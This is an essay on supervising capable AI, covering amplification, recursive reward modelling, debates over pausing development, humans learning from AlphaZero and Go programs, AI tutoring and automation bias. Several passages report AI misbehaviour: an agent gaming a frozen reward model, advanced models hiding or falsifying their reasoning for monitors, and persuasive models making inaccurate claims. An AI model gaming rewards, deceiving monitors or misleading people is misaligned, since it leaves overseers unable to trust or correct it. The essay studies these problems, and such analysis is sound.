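In principle, the method could produce a model far more capable than one person. Suppose the person always consults two copies of the model, and the model imitates perfectly. After the first round, the model can do what one person can do. In the second round, the person works with two copies of that model, so the model learns to do the work of three people. The next team does the work of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 people. After *n* rounds, the model can do the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds, although the person never works with more than two copies at a time.

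### Splitting a question about public transport

Christiano and colleagues work through the question of which of two designs for a city's public transport system is better. Training a model to copy human opinions would limit it to human judgment, and finding out how such systems actually turn out takes about ten years. The person instead asks the copies questions like these:

- Which design would be more useful?
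  - Which routes and groups of passengers would each serve well or badly?
  - How many people would travel, and could the busiest sections carry them?
  - How often would services be late or unavailable?
- Which design would cost more?
  - What did comparable projects cost, and how does this one differ?
  - What would maintenance cost over the years?
  - How much disruption would construction cause?
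- What could go wrong with each design?

Suppose the person learns from the replies that the first design would save the average commuter six minutes a day, while the second would be a fifth cheaper but leave a hospital without a night service. To choose between them, the person has to decide how much the night service matters, and the model learns from that decision along with everything else. This is how human aims are meant to get into the system. Nobody writes down a reward, and the goal is implicit in how the person combines the replies.

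Once the model can compare two designs directly, the person can use that comparison as one step in answering a larger question, such as how the city should grow over the next thirty years. Splitting the work among copies of the model doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the single copy can still learn from the group.

### Borrowing the loop from AlphaGo Zero

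In a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano had compared the method to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in much the same way as AlphaZero. The model's direct answer corresponds to the Go network's first guess at a move, and the person working with several copies of the model corresponds to the search that improves on that guess.

Christiano found the comparison with AlphaGo Zero promising because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that faithfully reflects what people care about, and it isn't clear where to get one. A loop like AlphaGo Zero's needs only a way to turn a fairly good judgment into a better one. If that step also preserved the aims the system started with, people could repeat it many times and end up with a system that was powerful and on their side. Christiano thought letting a system "think longer" might preserve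 those aims if they were close enough to the right ones to begin with, but he did not think searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would.

The comparison has an important weakness. In Go, the result of each game stops the program's guesses from drifting away from reality, but amplification has no final score. A participant in the discussion of the essay conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for testing amplification. AlexMennen (2018) also observed, in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, that in Go people tend to measure success on a single scale and see no difference between a program's ability and its aims. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore good evidence that the loop can increase ability, but not that it preserves aims.

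The tests of amplification used five artificial puzzles. In one, the model receives a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must say where an item will be after as many as 63 steps. To find where an item is after twelve steps, the splitter asks where it is after six, then where six more steps lead from there. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of worked examples.

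So the loop can be stable without an outside score, at least on puzzles. But a hand-written program split the tasks in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed a method closely related to amplification that uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. People train a first assistant on their own ratings. The assistant then helps them rate the work of a second, more capable system, which helps them rate a third. For example, a user training a system to write fantasy novels can't read thousands of complete drafts. Assistants could summarise each draft's plot, check its grammar and describe how its characters develop, and the user would rate the draft based on their reports.

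Using a reward makes it easier for a system to go beyond what its supervisors could have written, but it brings back reward hacking. In an experiment that Leike and colleagues describe, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it on an Atari video game. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend that people give feedback throughout training to correct loopholes as the agent finds them. But as the chain of assistants gets longer, the user does a smaller share of the checking and depends more on the assistants.

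### Do the errors add up?

Leike and colleagues compare the chain to mathematical induction, which proves that a statement holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first and that each case guarantees the next. If people can trust the first system, and a trustworthy assistant always leads to a trustworthy successor, they can trust the whole chain. But induction needs each step to hold exactly, and training is never exact. They call it "an important open question" whether small mistakes grow along the chain.

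Suppose each member of the team of 1,023 in the earlier example is right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the final answer. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.99 to the power of 1,023, or about 0.003%. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents that can outvote a mistaken member. If three copies did each piece of work and the majority decided, the chance would rise to about 74%, as long as the copies made their mistakes independently. But copies of the same model often make the same mistake, which is how R-Zero came to treat its own consistent errors as correct answers. Leike and colleagues also suggest training some agents to look for mistakes, which seems more promising if those agents can notice things the others miss.

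The splitting can also leave something out. If nobody asks about night services, the system gains nothing by providing them, and it may cut them to improve something that people do check. Leike and colleagues would have one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions, which helps only if the second agent can identify what the first left out.

Some tasks may not split at all. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They reply that the problem has to be split only during training, and that the finished model can use whatever shortcuts it has learned. They also point out that human organisations often achieve much more than their members could alone. This is a good answer to the complaint about efficiency, but it doesn't help with a problem on which several copies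 of the model do no better than one, because the model then has nothing more to learn from the copies working together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a broader complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He wrote that Christiano's answers to particular objections tended to make other difficulties worse, and that he could see no "concrete setup" in which the whole scheme worked at once. Experiments on puzzles can't answer this complaint, because the difficulties he had in mind concern much more capable systems.

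Companies already use models to judge other models' behaviour during training. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The paper also reports finding no research on how human supervision could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that AI now produces.

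Even a method that worked could be too slow. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay guessed that amplification had only a 5% chance of producing a highly capable system in at most twice the time that unrestricted methods would take, and a 60% chance of doing so in at most a hundred times as long. These are one person's guesses, and another participant put the chance that things would go well without any coordination at about 50%. But if safe methods are much slower, someone has to stop developers who use faster methods from building such a system first.

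### Good's condition

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wanted people to build very intelligent machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined educating a machine to the level of a young Newton, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a better one. He expected an explosion of scientific progress to follow, perhaps in 1978. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines.

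Good added a condition in a better-known essay of 1965. The first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would need the machine's advice to control it, but they could rely on that advice only if they already knew the machine was docile.

Supporters of restraint want people to meet Good's condition before they build the machine. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern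 machine learning.

By November 2026, some people inside the leading companies had reached a similar conclusion. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said companies should stop training new models entirely. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

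The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning makes models better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safeguards. The second is that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and the report does not say how many of them want training to stop. The report is therefore better evidence that the disagreement exists than of how many people are on each side.

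Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has publicly raised some of the same concerns. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that OpenAI has checked its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. He reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models can now do more without writing anything out and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He published this within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which set off a debate inside the company about how fast to go, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

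### The case against stopping

A company that stops alone may be overtaken by less careful ones. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, calls for a slowdown but makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The argument is strong against one company stopping alone, but much weaker against all of them stopping together. Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back by itself when necessary, but he wants widely mandated safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that in November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would at least let companies agree on what they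 were limiting.

Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some people would die because of even a short pause. He still argues for slowing down so that work on the risks can catch up, and expects progress to seem fast anyway. His forecast is optimistic and he sells the technology, but supporters of a ban still have to accept that waiting could do real harm.

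The objection most relevant to supervision is that researchers may be unable to solve the problem without capable systems. Pachocki points out that human feedback training and the monitoring of written reasoning both developed alongside more capable models. He doubts that researchers, without help from more powerful AI, will soon have a good theory of how models behave in new situations. He also thinks people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against dangerous systems, which he considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

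Relying on more powerful AI to work out how to control AI raises Good's difficulty again, because people would have to trust the system's advice before they knew how to supervise it. The need for capable systems is also a better argument for studying existing models than for training stronger ones. Companies could stop training and still run experiments on their unreleased models, although an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

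Supporters of restraint have to say what evidence would justify lifting a ban. Sandwiching can show that a method works when experts are available to mark the results. No expert can do that for a system that outperforms all of them, so a decision to lift the ban would have to rely partly on how well the method had worked with weaker systems. Anyone who thinks that evidence can never be good enough is arguing for a permanent ban.

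## What people can learn from self-taught machines

Amplification and recursive reward modelling would give supervisors assistants, but another approach is to teach supervisors what the machine knows. A supervisor who understood the machine's ideas could judge more of its work, rather than having to accept its answers on trust or reject them. The best evidence on whether people can learn such ideas comes from chess and Go, because self-taught programs play both games far better than any human, and records of earlier human games show what people knew before these programs existed.

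### Looking for ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without any human games, but much of what it learned would be familiar to a chess teacher. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns the network formed during training. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not.

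Each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a list of numbers, called activations (z), for every board position. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, given by a list of weights, v. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, that should be high when the concept is present. They focused on two late layers in which AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the board positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied.

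They could not search for a concept by name, because they did not know what they would find. Instead they used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move, which settles on one line of play and rejects others. If some idea explains the choice, it should be more present at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of a rejected one. The task is therefore to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

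z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, respectively. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights in v. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, which makes v more likely to capture a single idea than a mixture. A v of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

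Suppose a layer produced only three activations. After one move, the first is 1 higher in the chosen line than in the rejected one, and the third is 1 lower. After two moves, the first is again 1 higher, but the third is now 2 higher. The difference in the third activation changes sign between the steps, so that activation can't explain the choice by itself. The smallest v that fits both steps puts all its weight on the first activation.

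### Filtering for ideas that are new and teachable

Schut and colleagues started their search for advanced ideas with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. Many of the resulting directions still described familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them.

The researchers first checked whether another network could learn the idea behind each direction. For each one, they collected other positions in which the same direction accounts for AlphaZero's choice. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that found the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the directions. For those that remained, 50 passes through a small set of examples taught the earlier version to play such positions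 as well as it would have after at least 10,000 further rounds of self-play training. It improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

They then tested each direction for novelty by trying to rebuild it from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer fit, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 directions passed both filters. An idea counted as novel if it was poorly represented in a sample of human games, so some player may still have thought of it.

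### Four champions take a test

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to find the best continuation in 12 or 16 positions, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

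| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to g5, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which would lose the game if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

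All four players improved, but that is a very small sample, and each player studied different concepts. Across the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the spread implied by those counts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin than the paper suggests.

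The study also had no control group. The players may have improved because they had warmed up, or because AlphaZero's solutions had prompted them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely in players who always look for unobvious ideas. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, much as they had trained the student network on random ones. The player who started with no correct answers gained the most, and the player who started with the most correct answers gained the least, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce.

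"Learned" here means that the players more often found AlphaZero's move in a new position of the same type, whether or not they could say what the idea was. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what unites the examples of a single concept for AlphaZero. Chess players can't put much of what they know into words, and coaches often teach through themed puzzles, so the result still counts as learning. But a supervisor who recognises a good move without being able to explain it will struggle to convince anyone else.

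The filters also limit the result, because Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction and kept only those that a network could learn from examples. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from its deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. People may therefore be able to learn some of what such a network has found but unable to learn much of the rest.

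### Go professionals since AlphaGo

Go players provide a much larger test. AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and within about a year professionals could study with similar programs at home. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

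The researchers measured the quality of each move by comparing it with the move chosen in the same position by KataGo, an open program that learned by self-play. A move's score was 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the two moves' estimated chances of winning. If KataGo's move had a 55% chance and the player's had 52%, the player's move scored 97. They measured a game's novelty by finding the point at which it first differed from every earlier game in the collection. The sooner it differed, the more novel the game.

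The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points on average, and new moves by about 1.1. The first new move in a game had scored about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one before the programs, but scored only about 0.1 worse afterwards.

Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a self-taught program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy machine solutions and pass them on. Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation in five ways:

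- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, so a player can't have memorised the answer. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, which would interrupt a memorised sequence. These replies had also improved.
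- They counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's. Players were still breaking new ground earlier.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests fairly convincingly rule out rote copying as the whole explanation, but they don't show that players understand why the programs' moves work. A player could learn a rule of thumb from a program, such as when to invade a corner, and apply it in new positions without knowing why it works. That would still produce better moves that differ from KataGo's.

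Other evidence also suggests that the programs caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean players in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may have limited their practice in other ways, but comparing these two groups is much better evidence than simply comparing players before and after the programs appeared. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

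How players could study a program seems to have mattered too. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals to compare two periods. In the first, players could see only AlphaGo's games. In the second, they could run a program themselves and see how it evaluated different moves, and their play improved. People probably learn more from a machine by testing their own moves on it than by studying a record of its best games.

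### How far behind the players remain

*Computers and chess masters* reports that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points per move in less than two years. The programs are still far ahead of people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the scale's formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

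*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the remaining difference is related to how entangled a position is. It measures entanglement by treating groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network. The link between two points is stronger if placing a stone at random tends to change KataGo's forecast of who will control both. In a highly entangled position, a player can't settle one fight without affecting several others.

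Professional games have become more entangled, and by this measure they are now close to those of Leela Zero, another self-taught program. But professionals make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low. Players have apparently learned to enter the kinds of positions that programs handle well, but not to play them as well as the programs do.

AlphaGo can't have caused the whole change in style, because entanglement began to rise around 2008, when weaker programs that did not teach themselves were improving. It peaked between 2016 and 2019. Entanglement alone is also weak evidence of understanding, since beginners' games are even more entangled than professionals', mainly because beginners get into so many messy local fights.

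### Language models as teachers

AlphaZero and KataGo can show people only moves and numbers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that newer models can explain their moves in English, which might speed up human learning. An explanation helps only if it gives the real reason for the move, and models have sometimes given misleading accounts of their reasoning.

The AI tutors that schools and universities use are language models trained largely on human text, and they teach what people already know. Trials of these tutors show which ways of using a machine lead to learning and which only produce correct answers. They can't show whether people can learn an idea that no person has had.

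In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), Kestin, Miller and colleagues tested a tutor called PS2 Pal on 194 students in a Harvard physics course. For one topic, half the students worked at home with the tutor while the other half attended class, and for the next topic they swapped. The median test score was 2.75 before the lesson. Afterwards it was 4.5 for students who used the tutor and 3.5 for those in class, so the tutor's students gained more than twice as much. They also typically finished in 49 minutes, while the class took an hour. The comparison was demanding because students in the class worked through problems together with feedback from an instructor instead of listening to a lecture.

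*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a trial published in 2025, measured what students knew right after a single lesson, so it does not show whether they remembered more by the end of the course.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result from a high school in Turkey. The trial covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which included material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took a test without AI. The table compares the AI groups with the pupils who had only textbooks and notes, using figures from the trial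 and from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Tool | Practice problems solved | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting answers from it during practice instead of working them out themselves.

Unlike GPT Base, PS2 Pal and GPT Tutor made students do some of the thinking before revealing an answer, and they used material from people who taught the subject. The broadcaster KQED reported that PS2 Pal had the same feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class and was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the solution. The Turkish trial introduced hints and teachers' material together, so it can't show which prevented the harm.

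These features probably explain why GPT Tutor did no harm, but they can't fully explain the gains at Harvard, because GPT Tutor's pupils solved more than twice as many practice problems as the textbook group but did no better on the test. The Harvard tutor replaced a whole lesson for university students, while the Turkish one helped school pupils with practice, and either difference could matter. The Turkish result also shows that how well people perform while using a teaching tool can be a poor measure of how much they learn from it.

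### What newer studies add

Research from 2026 has not settled whether studying with AI helps people remember more. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* reports that medical students remembered more after studying with AI than after traditional study, and that the advantage was larger a week and a month later than on the day they studied. The students who remembered most described questioning the system repeatedly at their own pace, which fits the view that learners benefit when they do the work. However, the study also cites earlier research on ChatGPT that found the opposite effect on memory.

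*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three randomised trials with 281 medical students. In one trial, students with an AI tutor outperformed those with a human expert, while another found no significant difference.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better teacher. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled the results of many studies, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. It gives one possible explanation, that the lessons rarely needed anything the older model couldn't do. That would not apply to a machine teaching its own discoveries, which are hard to teach because learners lack the ideas needed to understand them.

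Teachers can rely on AI too heavily as well. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI support tool to randomly chosen teachers at a chain of Turkish schools. Most used it to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their pupils enjoyed the courses less, and the pupils' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. FutureEd reports that pupils whose teachers were already weaker also scored lower on final exams.

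### Losing a skill

While the Turkish pupils failed to acquire a skill, experienced professionals may lose one they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Such software learns from images that people have labelled, so it isn't self-taught. The study covers only examinations that the doctors carried out without the software. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

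A likely explanation is that doctors who get used to a machine pointing things out search less carefully without it. But the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, and it compared 1,443 examinations at only four centres. It gives good reason to check for loss of skill wherever people start using such software, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

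Go professionals used AI heavily over several years and got better. They studied with the programs but had to play their matches without them, so they regularly practised the skill they were trying to improve. Supervisors who use one machine to help check another's work may need similar practice, making some judgments unaided and then having them marked.

### Teaching people to supervise

AlphaZero's bishop move shows how learning from a machine could help someone supervise it. A supervisor who didn't know the idea behind the move might reject the detour to g5 as a waste of time. They might also approve it because AlphaZero is usually right, but then they would approve a blunder just as readily. A supervisor who knew why the pawn on h6 mattered could check whether the same reasoning applied in the current position.

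*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, connects the chess study to research on monitoring AI. Researchers have used directions inside other models to monitor and influence their behaviour. Methods that don't need people to label the concepts might keep working on systems more capable than people. If so, supervisors could learn what a system focuses on as well as what it recommends.

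However, none of the chess or Go studies measured whether people became better supervisors. The studies scored people's choices against a program's choices or estimates, so a player could score well just by learning to agree with the program. This matters less in chess and Go, because game results show that the programs are very strong. But a supervisor who had learned about a new drug only from the machine that designed it might share the machine's mistakes and be unable to notice them.

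A more useful experiment would show grandmasters a mixture of AlphaZero's best moves and bad moves that look equally strange, and ask which ones to reject. One group would first study the relevant concepts, and another would study unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. Researchers would identify the bad moves by having several strong programs play out the positions many times. If the first group rejected more of the bad moves but no more of the good ones, studying the concepts would have made them better supervisors.

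To find out whether people can keep pace, researchers would have to repeat this with a series of stronger programs and record how long players needed to study each one. They would also have to retest the players months later, without help. AlphaZero took nine hours to train at chess, while Go professionals took more than a year to absorb what they could from programs of that kind. If study time kept growing and new programs kept arriving quickly, people who could eventually learn every idea would still fall behind.

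## How AI advice changes human decisions

People who can't follow a machine's ideas may still have the final say over what it does. How much control this gives them depends on how they treat its advice. The advice may change their minds. They may rely on it so heavily that they approve wrong answers without noticing, or they may get used to handing over decisions they could have made themselves. The main evidence comes from language models and older prediction software rather than self-taught systems.

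### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a language model. The researchers used 19 models and 707 political issues, and told the models to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

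On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved them by nearly 12. Talking to a model moved opinions more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For an older version of GPT-4o, the effect was 41% larger. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

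| Change to the model | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in its initial training | 1.6 points |
| A second model picks its most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the one from seven months earlier | 3.5 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.4 points |

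For the second method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Developers who cannot afford the largest models can therefore still build persuasive AI.

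The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. But changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

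The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors probably came from making so many claims, and few people can check 22 claims in a short conversation. Like training on human feedback, choosing replies by their effect on the listener rewards whatever convinces people, whether or not it is true.

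Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI might surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce information almost instantly. The following year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that it had. But the British participants were paid and had to stay for at least two exchanges. It isn't clear how many people would choose to argue about politics at length with a chatbot, or how often a shift on a rating scale changes someone's vote.

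### When advice helps and when it hurts

When an AI program marks a suspicious area on a scan, a doctor decides how seriously to take it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI scored lower than whichever of the two did better alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.23 (the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores). The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

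Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outscored people without it by 0.53, compared with 0.64 in the earlier analysis. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

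AI agents found and read the papers for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured scores also exaggerates the shortfall slightly, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. But the same pattern appeared in both analyses, which used almost entirely different studies, so it is fairly convincing.

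These averages do not show that people follow machines blindly, because someone who accepted every answer would score exactly as well as the machine. If a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, the person introduces more errors than they correct.

Suppose a program answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working alone answers 80 correctly. The person then reviews the program's answers and reverses 15 of them, 5 that were wrong and 10 that were right. The final score is 85, which is better than the person would have done alone but worse than the program would have done alone.

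The reviewer improves the results only if more than half of the reversals are right. One in ten of the program's answers is wrong, so a warning sign justifies a reversal only if it is more than nine times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. If the program were right 99% of the time, the sign would have to be more than 99 times as common. Reviewers therefore need much stronger evidence to overrule machines as the machines become more accurate.

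### Why approval often adds little

Many laws and official guidelines rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can do this.

Automation bias is the tendency to examine a case less carefully because a machine has already assessed it. People miss problems that the machine did not flag and accept recommendations that other evidence contradicts. Experts do this too, and training reduces the problem without eliminating it. Police in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were.

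People who feel free to disagree with a machine may do so in the wrong cases. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. Several studies found that judges were more likely to make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. The advice can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, judges and law students who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations.

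Explaining the machine's answer doesn't reliably solve the problem. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found in a newer analysis that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. These findings are compatible, because trusting a machine that is usually right raises people's average score even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes.

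Green's most general argument is that organisations adopt these systems because the systems predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. Leike and colleagues assumed that checking work is usually easier than doing it, but they made an exception for bare yes-or-no answers. A risk score resembles those answers because it shows the reviewer no reasoning steps to check.

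Requiring human approval can also make matters worse by giving everyone false confidence. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a careless investigation. Green would require government agencies to show, before adopting a system, that the people meant to supervise it can do so.

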